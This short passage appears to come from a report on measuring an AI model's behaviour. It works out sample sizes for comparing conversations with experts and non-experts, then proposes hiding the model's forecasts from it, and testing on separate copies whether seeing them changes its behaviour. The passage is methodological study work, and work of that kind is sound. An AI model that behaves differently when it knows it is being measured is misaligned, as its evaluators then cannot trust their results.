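The measurements would take many trials. With 100 conversations of each kind and a true rate of 30 per cent, the difference between experts and non-experts has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect a five-point gap reliably. With 1,000 of each kind, the standard error is about two points.

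Experimenters should withhold the model's forecasts from it during the second round of measurements, in case they change its behaviour. They could also measure any such effect by showing the forecasts to only some copies of the model. They can't make this comparison with a person or a firm, which goes through each year only once.
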